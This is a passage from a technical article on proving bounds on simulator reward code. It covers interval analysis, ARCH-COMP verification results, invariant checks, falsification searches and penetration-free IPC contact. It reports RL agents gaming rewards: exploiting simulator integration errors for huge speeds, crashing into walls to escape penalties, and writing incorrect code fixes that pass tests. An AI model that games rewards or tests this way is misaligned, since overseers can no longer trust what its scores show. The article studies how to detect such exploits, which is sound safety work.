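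According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement, "hundreds if not thousands" of academic papers used the MuJoCo environments. One participant in the GitHub discussion argued that comparisons between methods were still valid if all the methods used the same MuJoCo version. That seems right for the task as it ran, but it was no longer the task that the reward code described.

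### Has anyone measured the false-alarm rate?

No published study appears to have measured how often sound bounds on simulator reward code give false alarms. The three sources described above explain how false alarms arise, but not how often each one causes them.

Research on related tools has mostly addressed other problems. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) classifies 11 types of fault and proposes a static checker, but none of the types is a faulty reward function. Three of the 19 practitioners surveyed for the paper raised problems with how people define tasks, including their rewards and evaluation metrics, but the researchers considered these not directly related to faults in the programs. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) applies the same general kind of sound analysis to the reward that a policy earns,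 but uses a model of the environment to do so.

The nearest measured figures come from programming tasks in which a set of tests determines the reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model try to write incorrect fixes that would pass the tests for 49 tasks. It appeared to succeed on 14, but on three of these the only fixes that passed were effectively the correct fix, so about a fifth of the flagged tasks were false alarms. When a stronger model tried this without seeing any of the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix.

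These percentages can't replace the missing rate. Rajan's method always produced a concrete fix, which he could run and compare with the correct one. An alarm from a sound bound comes with an input to the reward code, but not a sequence of actions that leads to that input.

A direct measurement would also be harder than it was for Astrée. Blanchet and colleagues had good reason to treat every alarm as false because the software they analysed had run for ten years without error. Years of uneventful training don't justify the same assumption about a simulator, since a more capable agent may reach states that earlier agents never found. A researcher would have to classify each alarm by finding a witness or proving that none exists, and the proof requires analysing the simulator.

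## Why is analysing the reward together with the simulator so much harder?

To dismiss an alarm as false, an analyst has to prove that no sequence of actions produces the flagged input. For the cart on the open track, a short argument about averages was enough. Such a short proof is rarely possible for a simulated robot with legs, and for some idealised machines no general method can determine whether such a sequence exists.

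### Systems that no algorithm can settle

A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model whose state has a discrete part, such as "foot on the ground", and a continuous part, such as positions and velocities. The discrete part switches between values, and each value has its own law for how the continuous part changes over time. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 cm/s or rises at 1 to 3 cm/s, depending on a valve.

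Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, meaning no algorithm can correctly determine for every automaton and target whether the automaton can reach the target. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by building automata that imitate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. An algorithm that decided reachability for these automata would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

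They also show that an algorithm for reachability exists if each variable's rate of change stays within fixed limits, as in the tank, the automaton never compares variables that have different limits, and a variable gets a fresh value from a fixed range whenever its limits change. Without this last condition, reachability is undecidable even if every variable is an ordinary clock except for one stopwatch, a clock that can pause.

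Mechanical contact breaks that condition. When the cart enters the wall, the law governing its velocity changes, but the velocity keeps the value it had just before. The same happens when a robot's foot lands on the floor.

In the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*, Mitra concludes that automatic verification of invariants is impossible for this class of models. That is true of the class as a whole, but an analyst can still prove invariants for many individual automata, including the cart on its open track.

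Even simple physical systems can raise undecidable questions. In *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, Miranda and Ramos (2025) consider a single particle that moves in straight lines on a flat table and bounces off fixed walls. They show how to shape the walls so that the particle's path carries out any given computation. The particle's position on a line segment encodes the simulated computer's memory, reflections off parabolic walls move the read-write head, and wavy walls read and write symbols. For some tables, therefore, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the particle reaches a given region. According to Miranda and Ramos, Moore suggested in the early 1990s that three-dimensional billiards could compute in this way, but doubted that lower-dimensional systems could.

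Their walls need infinitely many wiggles. The particle's position also has to be exact, because its digits hold an unlimited amount of memory, and no simulator stores a position that precisely.

### Finite but far too large

A simulator on a real computer has finite memory, so it has finitely many states. In principle, an analyst could explore them as Gross's tool explored the blood bank, but try every allowed action instead of only the one a policy chooses. The search must eventually stop, and the highest reward it finds is M_reach. Reachability is therefore decidable for every actual simulator, and neither the theorem on hybrid automata nor Rice's theorem rules this out.

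The simulator has too many states and actions to search exhaustively. HalfCheetah, the simulated animal that learned to cartwheel, has nine positions and nine velocities. Stored as 64-bit numbers, they take up 18 × 64 = 1,152 bits, which allow 2¹¹⁵² combinations, or about 10³⁴⁷. Most of these are surely unreachable, but the search could not finish even its first step. The animal has six motors, and each accepts about two billion different 32-bit commands between −1 and 1, which gives about 10⁵⁶ possible actions from a single starting state.

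### Stepping a set of states forward

There are too many states to check one at a time, so verification tools step whole sets of them forward. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) applies the policy and the law of motion to each set to get the next. The exact sets quickly become too complicated to compute, so tools over-approximate each one with a simpler shape, such as a box. Each step then starts from the previous box, including the parts the system can't reach, so the errors compound.

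This can happen quickly at the cart's wall. Ignoring the motor and drag, suppose the cart is moving backwards at 5 m/s and is between 0 and 0.1 m inside the wall. The spring adds between 0 and 200 m/s in the next step, so the new velocity lies between −5 and 195 m/s. Interval arithmetic puts the new position between −0.2 and 3.9 m.

Both ranges are sound, but the box that combines them contains a cart that is 0.2 m inside the wall and already moving forward at 195 m/s. No such cart exists, because the carts that gained the most speed have left the wall. The analysis nevertheless lets the spring push this imaginary cart again:

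| Steps | Upper bound on speed from boxes (m/s) | True maximum (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 195 |
| 2 | 595 | 195 |
| 10 | 10,995 | 195 |
| 50 | 254,995 | 195 |

After one simulated second, the bound is about 1,300 times too high.

Splitting the starting set helps a great deal. If the analyst divides the 0.1 m range into ten slices of 1 cm and treats each separately, all the carts in nine of the slices have left the wall after one step, and the bounds on their speed are exact. In the shallowest slice, some carts have left the wall and others haven't, so the analyst has to either split it again or cut the set at the wall's edge and follow the two parts separately. Ten slices of one variable take little computation, but dividing each of 18 variables into ten slices would make 10¹⁸ boxes.

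Tools can also use shapes that record relations between variables, such as the relation here between depth and exit speed. Even a much better shape can fail when paths diverge. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) describes a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both paths also contains the obstacle between them, so the analysis can't certify that the robot is safe, even though it never hits anything.

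Their alternative works backwards from the obstacle, computing sets that together contain every state from which the policy would drive the robot into it within a given number of steps. If the robot starts outside all of these sets, it is safe for that many steps. An analyst could check a reward alarm the same way, working backwards from the flagged states. In their example, the method certified a ground robot for which forward analysis had failed, but it used a simplified linear model of the robot's motion.

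### Counting contact modes

The analysis has to distinguish only two situations for the cart, inside the wall and outside it, but many more for a robot. A contact mode specifies which pairs of surfaces touch and whether each touching pair sticks or slides. With eight possible contacts, each either touching or apart, there are 2⁸ = 256 modes at every step. Over ten steps there are 256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁴. If each contact can be apart, sticking or sliding, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 modes per step and about 10³⁸ sequences over ten steps.

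Geometry rules out many of these modes because the eight corners of a rigid cube can't touch a flat floor independently of one another. The cube can be in the air, or rest on one of its 8 corners, 12 edges or 6 faces, which makes 27 modes instead of 256. But in a simulator with soft contacts, a nearly level cube can sink slightly into the floor with three corners of its bottom face below the surface and the fourth above it. This adds 24 modes, for a total of 51.

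Even then, ten steps of one cube allow up to 51¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, sequences. The real number is smaller, because a cube can't turn over completely in a hundredth of a second, but an analyser has to work out which changes are possible. Physical limits rule out fewer sequences for a four-legged robot, because it can usually put down any combination of its feet.

An analyser can merge sets that end up in the same mode instead of following every sequence separately. But merging discards information about which positions go with which velocities, as the boxes did at the wall. Most tools compromise between too many sets and sets that are too large by splitting for a while and then merging.

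The number of modes is a problem for existing software. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) reports that modern tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred discrete states. A single step with eight independent contacts has more modes than that.

### Solvers, collision code and GPUs

When several parts of a robot touch the ground, the contact forces depend on one another, because pressing harder with one foot changes the load on the rest. Physics engines often compute these forces by starting with an estimate and refining it until the changes fall below a tolerance or the solver reaches its iteration limit. A single simulation step therefore contains a loop, and the number of iterations depends on the state.

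Such loops defeat simple interval analysis. Suppose that each iteration replaces a force f with

f − 0.5 × (f − f*)

where f* is the correct force. This halves the error, so 20 iterations shrink an error of 1 N to about a millionth of a newton. But f appears twice, so interval arithmetic makes the range of possible forces 1.5 times as wide at each iteration. After 20 iterations, a range 1 N wide has become 3,325 N wide.

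An analyst could instead prove once that the solver always ends close to f*, and use that fact in place of the loop. The proof must cover runs that stop at the iteration limit. Ten iterations reduce an initial error of 1,000 N to about 1 N, but they leave nearly 1,000 N of an initial error of 1,000,000 N. An agent that learns to cause violent impacts could benefit from that remaining error, and a proof that holds only when the solver converges would not cover this case.

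Collision code adds sudden jumps to the law of motion. Before computing forces, the engine has to decide which shapes overlap and which way to push them apart. If it pushes objects out of a wall by the shortest route, the push reverses at the wall's middle, so analysing a set of states that spans the middle means covering both directions. Abate and colleagues note that verification methods commonly require the law of motion to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state can change the motion only by a proportionate amount. The reversal violates this requirement.

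Many engines also run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations at once and may add numbers in a different order each time. The order can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The same state and action can therefore lead to slightly different next states. An analyser can include this as a small error at each step, but a small difference may decide whether a foot touches the ground, and the motions with and without contact then diverge.

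### Policies that do not exist yet

Repeating a proof every time training changes the policy is slow. If a proof takes 33 seconds and training updates the policy 10,000 times, checking every version takes almost four days. If a proof takes 58 minutes, it takes more than a year. (The fastest and slowest successful proofs for one simulated aircraft, described below, took these times.)

Covering all policies at once avoids the repetition but gives up information that makes the sets smaller. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that a controller might apply its most extreme commands in every state, which no sensible controller does. Their method uses the relation between the network's observations and its commands. It was five times less conservative than an earlier method that also took the network into account, and took 150 times less computation. Before training there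 is no such relation to use, and an exploring agent may try extreme commands.

Working backwards helps a designer who wants to cover every policy. Rober and colleagues begin each backward step with the states from which some allowed command leads to the target, and this set doesn't depend on the policy. It is very conservative for their purpose, so they shrink it with bounds on the network's output, but the designer can keep the larger set.

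An aircraft problem in the 2026 competition for verification tools shows how much the choice of policy matters. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes VerticalCAS, a system that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. At most steps the pilot can choose among three accelerations, so ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The specification requires safety for all of them, but the competition let tools that couldn't handle this use a fixed rule instead, either always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

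For one of the four starting climb rates, two tools proved the system safe under the middle rule but found a violation under the worst-case rule. Choosing the worst acceleration at each step may still miss the worst sequence, since a choice that looks harmless now might lead to more danger later.

Analysing every policy at once is sometimes easier than analysing just one. On the open track, the weighted-average argument covers all motor commands together and is simpler than an analysis of any particular neural network. But such arguments depend on a convenient invariant, and nobody has a reliable way of finding one for a walking robot.

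### What verification tools can handle

The competition, ARCH-COMP, is a friendly comparison of research software. Its category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026, with twelve benchmark problems and four tools. Each benchmark has a trained network, equations of motion, a set of starting states and a requirement to prove or disprove. The results of the three tools that used the standard setting were:

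| Tool | Instances reported | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Eight of the 23 instances are variants of VerticalCAS. Between them, the tools settled every instance except a spacecraft-docking problem. But CORA could prove the CartPole instance, in which a cart balances a pole, only for a smaller set of starting states, with the range of each of the four variables cut to 40%. That leaves under 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how often the controller makes a decision, which is once every 0.02 seconds.

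The largest problems have 12 state variables. In one of them, a quadrotor has to reach a given height and stay there during a 5-second run. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of each of the six uncertain starting variables was shrunk by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. Because good tools differ this much, success on one problem is weak evidence of success on the next.

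Small problems can also be hard to verify. JuliaReach took nearly 14 minutes to prove that a double pendulum with four state variables stays within limits for one second, down from 40 minutes in 2025. The docking problem also has four variables, and its motion is linear. Simulations suggest that its controller is correct, but no tool has proved it. The controller must obey a speed limit that rises with distance, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. Reward code often combines variables in similar ways, so proving a bound on the reward could be hard for the same reason.

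Analysis time also depends on how the controller was trained. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to analyse a network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to analyse one whose training allowed for uncertainty in the state. The equations and the requirement were the same for both.

None of the twelve benchmarks has objects that collide. The nearest is a cart that a spring ties permanently to a wall, so the law of motion never switches. A comparison of the quadrotor with HalfCheetah, a standard locomotion task and a modest one, shows what is missing:

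| | Quadrotor benchmark | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 12 | 18 |
| Motor commands | 3 | 6 |
| Length of a run | 5 s | 50 s |
| Decisions per run | 50 | 1,000 |
| Contact | None | Feet and body against the floor |
| Policies to cover | One | All, if the check comes before training |

Contact, the length of the run and the range of policies are much more serious differences than the number of variables or the policy network. The number of variables is the least worrying. Everett and colleagues applied their method to a system with 270 state variables, although their basic method is for linear systems without contact. The policy network needn't be an obstacle either, because the competition's networks have up to about a thousand neurons and researchers often train HalfCheetah with networks of that size or smaller.

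The survey by Marzari and colleagues gives a similar picture of the wider field. Only three of the methods in its main table work over more than one step, and it identifies scale as the main bottleneck for multi-step methods. It also notes that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks. ARCH-COMP partly fills that gap, but its organisers used the same twelve problems in 2025 and 2026, and the returning tools settled essentially the same instances in both years.

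### Proofs about the wrong system

The competition's benchmarks are equations, and the tools prove statements about the equations' exact solutions. A reinforcement learning agent trains in a program that only approximates such solutions, so a statement proved about the equations may not hold for that program.

An ideal spring returns only the energy it absorbed, so a tool given the cart's equations could correctly report a maximum speed of about 5 m/s. But in the simulator, the cart leaves the wall at up to 195 m/s.

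Better tools don't fix this. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with a guaranteed error margin, so that the result contains the exact solution of the equations. This is what an engineer wants when analysing a real aircraft, but when analysing a simulator, it leaves out the integration errors that Sims's swimming creatures exploited.

Even a small difference in timing can reverse a result. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that this controller meets its requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse a network that adjusts its command continuously. That change makes the same controller fail, because the pendulum arrives too late from one corner of the starting set.

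The model under analysis must therefore be the simulator's own update rule, with its time step, its order of operations and, where it matters, its rounding. Otherwise the analyst has to prove that a simpler model allows everything the simulator can do. If F(s, a) is the set of next states that the simpler model allows, the condition is

simulator(s, a) ∈ F(s, a) for every state s and action a that the analysis covers

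Abate and colleagues automate a proof of this kind for differential equations. They train a small neural network to imitate the law of motion, and a logic solver then searches for a state where the network's error exceeds a chosen margin. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and try again. If it proves that no such state exists, the network with its error margin is a simpler model that includes every behaviour of the original system, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the original. A violation in the model may be a false alarm caused by the margin.

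For this to work, the solver needs the law of motion as a formula. For a physics engine, that formula would have to include the collision code and the engine's own iterative solver, which the analyst hoped to avoid. A continuous network also can't closely follow a sudden jump, so the margin would have to be at least half the size of the jump. At the middle of a wall, the push reverses direction, so the margin would have to be at least as large as the push.

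Any such proof also applies only to one version of the simulator. An update that changes the contact solver can invalidate it, just as the Ant robot's contact costs depended on the installed version of MuJoCo.

### When the model is finite

Many of these difficulties disappear if the environment has a manageable number of discrete states, as gridworlds and small inventory problems do. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM takes a model written as a list of rules, builds every state reachable from the start, and can compute the maximum expected reward over all policies.

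One standard method, value iteration, gives each state a value V(s) and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The calculation covers every policy without listing any, because it chooses the best action separately in each state. (PRISM's usual queries add up rewards without discounting, but a 1% chance of ending the run at each step has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99.)

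The three-state loop with the faulty bonus shows what this can find. At C, the agent can finish for a total of 11 (10 for the goal plus the bonus of 1) or go back to A for no immediate reward. When the calculation starts from values of zero, finishing is worth more for the first three rounds. By then V(A) has reached 12.77, so in the fourth round going back to A is worth 0.99 × 12.77 = 12.64, which is more than finishing. The values settle at 67.00 for A and 66.33 for C, and the best policy circles forever. The model checker reports both the excessive return and the behaviour that earns it.

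This method can easily handle the blood bank, which has 1,684,220 states, but not HalfCheetah, even on a coarse grid. Ten values for each of HalfCheetah's 18 variables make 10¹⁸ cells, and storing one 64-bit number per cell would take eight million terabytes.

A grid this coarse would also describe the motion badly. When the cart bounces off the wall, each extra millimetre of depth adds 2 m/s to its exit speed, so a cell 1 cm wide covers exit speeds that differ by up to 20 m/s. A sound analysis has to allow for all of these speeds at every bounce. Narrowing the range to 1 m/s would require cells half a millimetre wide.

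## What can be done between the two extremes?

A designer who can't analyse a whole physics engine can still use some knowledge of the simulator when analysing the reward code. Several methods do this and take less work than a full closed-loop proof, though each provides only part of what that proof would.

### Checking invariants at every step

A declared range removes alarms even if it is wrong. The simplest remedy is for the designer to prove a reward bound assuming the declared invariants hold, and for the simulator to check those invariants at every step.

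The loss of an Ariane 5 rocket shows that an unchecked assumption can be disastrous. According to *Verification of Embedded Software*, the engineers reasoned from physical limits and large safety margins that they could leave some variables unprotected. But Ariane 5 had a different early trajectory from Ariane 4, with a considerably higher horizontal velocity. A value overflowed, and the resulting exception shut down the inertial reference system's processor, which led to the loss of the rocket.

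For the cart, checking that it is outside the wall gives an earlier warning than checking that its speed is at most 5 m/s. The cart's reward is its speed, so the speed check fails only when the reward is already excessive. The weighted-average argument shows that the speed can't pass 5 m/s until the cart has been inside the wall. In the earlier example, the cart is 5 cm inside the wall one step before it earns 95.

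A strict check that x is never negative would also flag harmless contact, such as a cart leaning on the wall with 5 N, which sits 0.05 mm inside. The designer can allow a depth of 2 mm and still prove the bound. Let c be 1. A cart inside the wall has either just entered, so its velocity is negative, or was already inside and failed to get out in one step, so its velocity is below 0.002/0.02 = 0.1 m/s. In the next step the spring adds at most

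0.02 × 100,000 × 0.002 = 4 m/s

and the motor adds at most 0.1 m/s, so the new velocity is below 4.2 m/s. Once the cart is outside, the open-track argument applies again.

A check written as "continue only if x is at least −0.002" also catches an undefined position, which "stop if x is below −0.002" would let through.

If the proof is correct and no check fails, every reward in that run was at most 5. This doesn't cover runs that nobody has made. The proof may also leave something out, such as a second wall further down the track, so the reward bound is worth checking too. If the bound fails while the invariants hold, the proof is wrong. Neither the proof nor the checks help against an agent that circles to collect rewards of ordinary size.

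### What the program does when a check fails

The safest response is to stop training and show the designer the offending run. In a long training job with many simulators running at once, it is more convenient to end only that run or limit the reward, then continue training. But either of these changes the task, and the agent will adapt to the change.

Suppose the cart starts 1 m in front of the wall and has to reach a point 100 m ahead. The designer wants it to hurry, so it earns −1 at every step until it arrives. Driving there at full force takes 1,049 steps. Reversing at full force puts the cart 16 mm inside the wall after 35 steps, where the position check fails and ends the run:

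| Behaviour | Steps | Total reward | Discounted return (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the goal | 1,049 | −1,049 | −100.0 |
| Reverse into the wall | 35 | −35 | −29.7 |

The best policy is now to crash, because the check that stops the cart from flying out of the wall at high speed also gives the agent a quick way to escape the step penalty. The designer can remove this incentive by penalising a violation by a further 100, which is the discounted total of the step penalties for never finishing.

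When rewards are mostly positive, ending the run usually deters violations because the agent loses its future rewards. But if the program checks the cart's speed only after giving the reward, the agent still gets one reward of up to 195 before the run ends, as much as it would get from 39 steps at top speed.

Clipping the reward has a different weakness. With the original velocity reward capped at 5, a bounce can't earn more than 5 per step, but it still brings the cart to top speed at once, while driving forwards from rest takes a few seconds to get there. With c at 1 and γ at 0.99, driving forwards returns 336. Reversing into the wall from 1 m away and then driving forwards returns 311, so the cap makes the bounce not worthwhile at that distance. From 25 cm away, the same detour returns 409, so the agent does better by using the wall.

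Clipping can also erase differences that the designer wanted. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai et al., 2026) proposes a benchmark of deliberately broken agents, with reward clipping as one of the planned faults. Its gridworld has treasures worth 10 and 1. Clipping removes the difference between them, so the agent no longer has a reason to cross the board for the large one.

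A designer who can't stop the training could discard any run that violates an invariant. The agent then gets no reward for the violation, but this wastes the run's computation and doesn't teach the agent to avoid violations.

### Turning an alarm into a target

Run-time checks detect a bad state only if an agent happens to reach it. When analysis of the reward code alone raises an alarm, a designer can search for the bad state deliberately by training a second agent that is rewarded only for reaching it. Engineers who test control systems call this kind of search falsification. If the search succeeds, the recorded actions are a witness that the alarm is true.

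For the cart, the alarm is that v′ can exceed 5. Suppose the searching agent earns 1 whenever v′ exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. If the wall is 1 m behind the start, even random switching between full forward and full reverse will probably succeed, because it typically moves the cart a metre within a few hundred steps. A slow bump is enough, since a cart that enters the wall at 0.5 m/s can leave at up to 19.5 m/s. If the wall is 100 m away, random switching typically needs about a million steps to reach it, although constant full reverse takes only 1,049.

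Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the target speed, the natural way to guide the search, fails for the cart because the agent drives forwards, settles just below 5 m/s and never visits the wall.

The designer can find a better search target by working back one step. If v is at most 5, the update can produce a v′ above 5 only when w(x) is positive, which requires a negative x. The designer can therefore replace "exceed 5 m/s" with "get behind the start of the wall", which an agent rewarded for moving backwards will soon do. The backward reachability method of Rober and colleagues uses the same idea, but this search doesn't need a sound approximation of all the states that lead to the target. It can use any promising intermediate state, because the simulator checks the final result.

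The search must begin in an allowed starting state and use only allowed actions. Editing the simulator's memory to place the cart inside the wall would produce a speed of 95 m/s, but it wouldn't show that an agent can get there. The designer should also record the random seeds and the simulator version so that the witness can be replayed. On a GPU, these records may not be enough to reproduce a collision that is sensitive to small numerical differences.

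A confirmed alarm may not be a reward hack. The flagged reward may occur only once, at the end of a detour that lowers the total return, so training on the original reward would not favour it. To check, the designer has to compare the return of the whole witness trajectory with that of the intended behaviour.

A failed search is only weak evidence that the target can't be reached. If 1,000 independent runs of one searching policy never reach the target, the designer can be 95% confident that this policy reaches it in fewer than about 0.3% of runs, but another policy might reach it every time. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared only after more than 100 million episodes, so a search that stopped earlier could easily have missed it.

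### Replaying suspicious runs

Many of the simulator exploits described earlier depend on details of the numerical method. A designer can repeat the highest-reward runs with a smaller time step, or in another physics engine, and check whether the reward stays high.

This works well for the cart. The table compares a bounce, for a cart that is 5 cm inside the wall when the spring first acts in the original simulator, with one second of ordinary driving from rest:

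| Behaviour | Speed with 0.02 s steps | Speed with 0.001 s steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the wall after entering at 5 m/s | 95 m/s | 4.98 to 5.02 m/s |
| Driving forwards for 1 s (c = 1) | 3.18 m/s | 3.16 m/s |

The smaller step changes ordinary driving by about 0.6% and removes almost all of the gain from the bounce. It also needs 20 times as many steps, but only for the few suspicious runs.

A replay in a second simulator can either repeat the recorded actions or run the policy again. Repeating the actions tests a single trajectory more directly, but small differences between the simulators accumulate, and a legged robot may fall because its foot landed a millimetre to one side. Running the policy again lets it correct for such differences, but it may then do something else entirely, including finding a new exploit in the second simulator.

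A large drop in reward shows that the behaviour depends on something that changed between the two simulators. It doesn't show which simulator is wrong, or that the agent was exploiting anything. Li, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) give an example from computer graphics in *Incremental Potential Contact*. They simulated rollers pulling a soft armadillo figure between them, using the same settings as in an earlier simulator. The figure alternately stuck and slipped in their simulator but not in the earlier one. They think the earlier method made the material artificially soft by simplifying its elasticity at each step. The sticking and slipping also disappeared in their own simulator when they made the material five times softer, which supports this explanation.

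Smaller time steps don't always remove an error either. Li and colleagues simulated a chain of five links with the finite-element solver in Houdini, a visual effects program, and still saw links pass through one another with steps of about a millisecond and 16 collision passes. Another solver in the same program avoided this, but longer chains needed many more passes or smaller steps, which made the material stiffer and introduced sideways forces. A replay with those settings would have changed the material as well as the time step.

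Moving a policy out of a learned simulator is the same kind of replay. When the Doom agents trained at low temperatures were moved, their survival time collapsed, which correctly indicated that their policies were useless.

Robot trials are usually much smaller. In Amigo and colleagues' trial, the robot lifted a real box in eight of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The eight successes rule out a policy that depends entirely on teleporting boxes, but the two failures could have come from exploits, sensor noise or ordinary control errors.

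A behaviour that still earns its reward when replayed in another simulator may still be exploiting a fault. The boat that circled the lagoon would earn its points in any faithful copy of the game. Box surfing would also work in another engine that kept the same movement rule. Replay detects differences between simulators, so it misses both reward faults and environment faults that the simulators share.

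### Simulators that keep objects apart

A designer can choose a simulator that never lets objects overlap, instead of looking for runs in which they do. Incremental Potential Contact (IPC), introduced by Li and colleagues, guarantees that deformable objects won't overlap at any speed, stiffness or time step. The survey *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* (2026) reports that IPC has become very popular in recent years.

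IPC treats each time step as a minimisation problem. For the cart, let x̂ be the position it would reach if the wall weren't there. Without a wall, the new position minimises ½(x − x̂)², which is smallest at x̂ itself. IPC adds a barrier term that depends on the distance d between two surfaces:

b(d) = −(d − d̂)² × ln(d/d̂) when d is between 0 and d̂

b(d) = 0 when d is at least d̂

The constant d̂ is a small distance chosen by the user. The barrier has no effect on objects further apart than d̂, and it grows without limit as the gap closes.

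The barrier alone can't keep objects apart, because the solver finds the minimum by moving in jumps, and a long jump could carry an object across the barrier to the far side of a wall, where the energy is finite again. Before each jump, IPC therefore traces the straight path of every nearby surface and calculates how far the objects can move before any of them touch. It limits the jump to less than that distance, then shortens it further if necessary until the energy falls. Objects that start apart are still apart after every jump, even if the solver hasn't yet found the minimum.

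For the cart, this makes a full reward proof possible. The distance to the wall is x, and the simulator minimises

½(x − x̂)² + κ·b(x)

where κ sets the strength of the barrier. If the new position is at least d̂ from the wall, the barrier exerts no force, so the cart has moved exactly as on the open track. Otherwise the new position is less than d̂. The old position was above zero, so the cart moved forwards by less than d̂, and its velocity is less than d̂/0.02. With d̂ at 1 mm, that is 0.05 m/s. As long as the solver reaches the minimum, the speed never exceeds 5 m/s whatever the policy does, and 5 is a sound bound.

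The collision is still unrealistic. A cart that hits the wall at 5 m/s almost stops within two steps, but a springy wall should send it back at nearly 5 m/s. The simulator has lost energy instead of creating it, so an agent rewarded for stopping quickly could use the wall as a brake.

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a deformable ball hit a fixed board 2 cm thick at up to 1,000 m/s, with time steps of 0.02 s. At the top speed, the ball would have moved 20 m in one step, a thousand times the board's thickness, but it bounced off. The same guarantee would have stopped the ramps in hide-and-seek from going through the wall.

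The method is slow. Li and colleagues used a four-core processor to simulate six seconds of twisting rods with a mesh of about 2,500 points. This took 44 seconds with steps of 0.1 s and 862 seconds with steps of 0.002 s, or 7 to 144 times slower than real time. At intermediate step sizes, each step took about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, a million steps would take four or five days, and reinforcement learning often needs many millions. A robot made of rigid parts has far fewer variables than this mesh, so the comparison is rough.

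### What a penetration-free simulator leaves open

IPC's guarantee assumes that nothing touches in the starting state, so a designer who wants a block resting on a table has to leave a small gap between them. The guarantee also doesn't cover friction. Li and colleagues found cases with large deformations or fast impacts in which their friction calculation didn't converge, so the simulated friction forces might not match the direction of sliding.

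The mathematical argument also assumes that the collision test never misses a contact, but programs use rounded numbers, which can cause misses. Li and colleagues tried the available code for two published tests meant to be robust, and both programs missed critical collisions. They then wrote an exact version that used fractions, but it was about 30 times slower than their ordinary test, so they used it only to recheck three difficult simulations, in which it found no intersections.

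*No Free Slide* (2023) reports that IPC can produce spurious contact forces. In one test, a program had to work backwards from a desired result to the right design. With IPC, false "energy walls" kept the program from finding the solution, but with an alternative contact model it succeeded in eight steps. Contact forces can therefore be wrong even when objects don't overlap, and an agent might be able to push against these false forces.

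Later work extends the guarantee. Li, Kaufman and Jiang (2020), in *Codimensional Incremental Potential Contact*, cover thin structures such as cloth and rods, and Huang, Paik and colleagues (2025) work on a newer form of the contact energy. Ferguson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Intersection-free Rigid Body Dynamics*, cover rigid bodies, which are more relevant to most robots. The corners of a rotating body move along curves, so they had to replace the straight-line collision test. They use a component that is guaranteed to be correct even with rounding. They describe the method as "less efficient than alternatives" but report that it handles scenes the other simulators they tested can't handle without tuning.

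Some robot simulators now include IPC. *Midas* is built on IPC, and its developers used the simulator to train agents to put pegs in holes without any overlap. In Genesis World, another simulator, IPC is optional. The *IPC coupler* documentation page recommends it when accuracy and robustness matter more than speed, and suggests the default method for coarse contact between rigid objects.

The page's example of a robot arm picking up a soft cube shows how narrow the protection can be. Only the two fingers take part in IPC, and the settings turn off IPC's handling of contact with the ground and between rigid bodies. A designer who relied on the simulator's general reputation might assume the whole arm was covered.

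### Adding a model of the physics to the analyser

Simulation covers only the runs that someone carries out, even with a guaranteed invariant. To cover all runs in advance, the designer can return to sound analysis but give the analyser a small model of the physical system instead of independent input ranges.

Cousot (2005), in *Integrating Physical Systems in the Static Analysis of Embedded Control Software*, proposed turning the model of a physical system into code that advances in discrete steps and analysing it together with the control program. He observed that Astrée could prove aircraft software free of run-time errors with almost no assumptions about the aircraft, but that proving stability also requires a model of the aircraft. The four-page paper reports no experiments.

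The proposal suits reward code well, because a simulator is already a physical model written as code. For the cart, the analyser would read the reward together with the two update lines, including their 0.02 s step, which causes the fast bounce. Cousot notes that a separate simulation may use different discretisation and rounding from the control program, and analysing both together removes the discrepancy.

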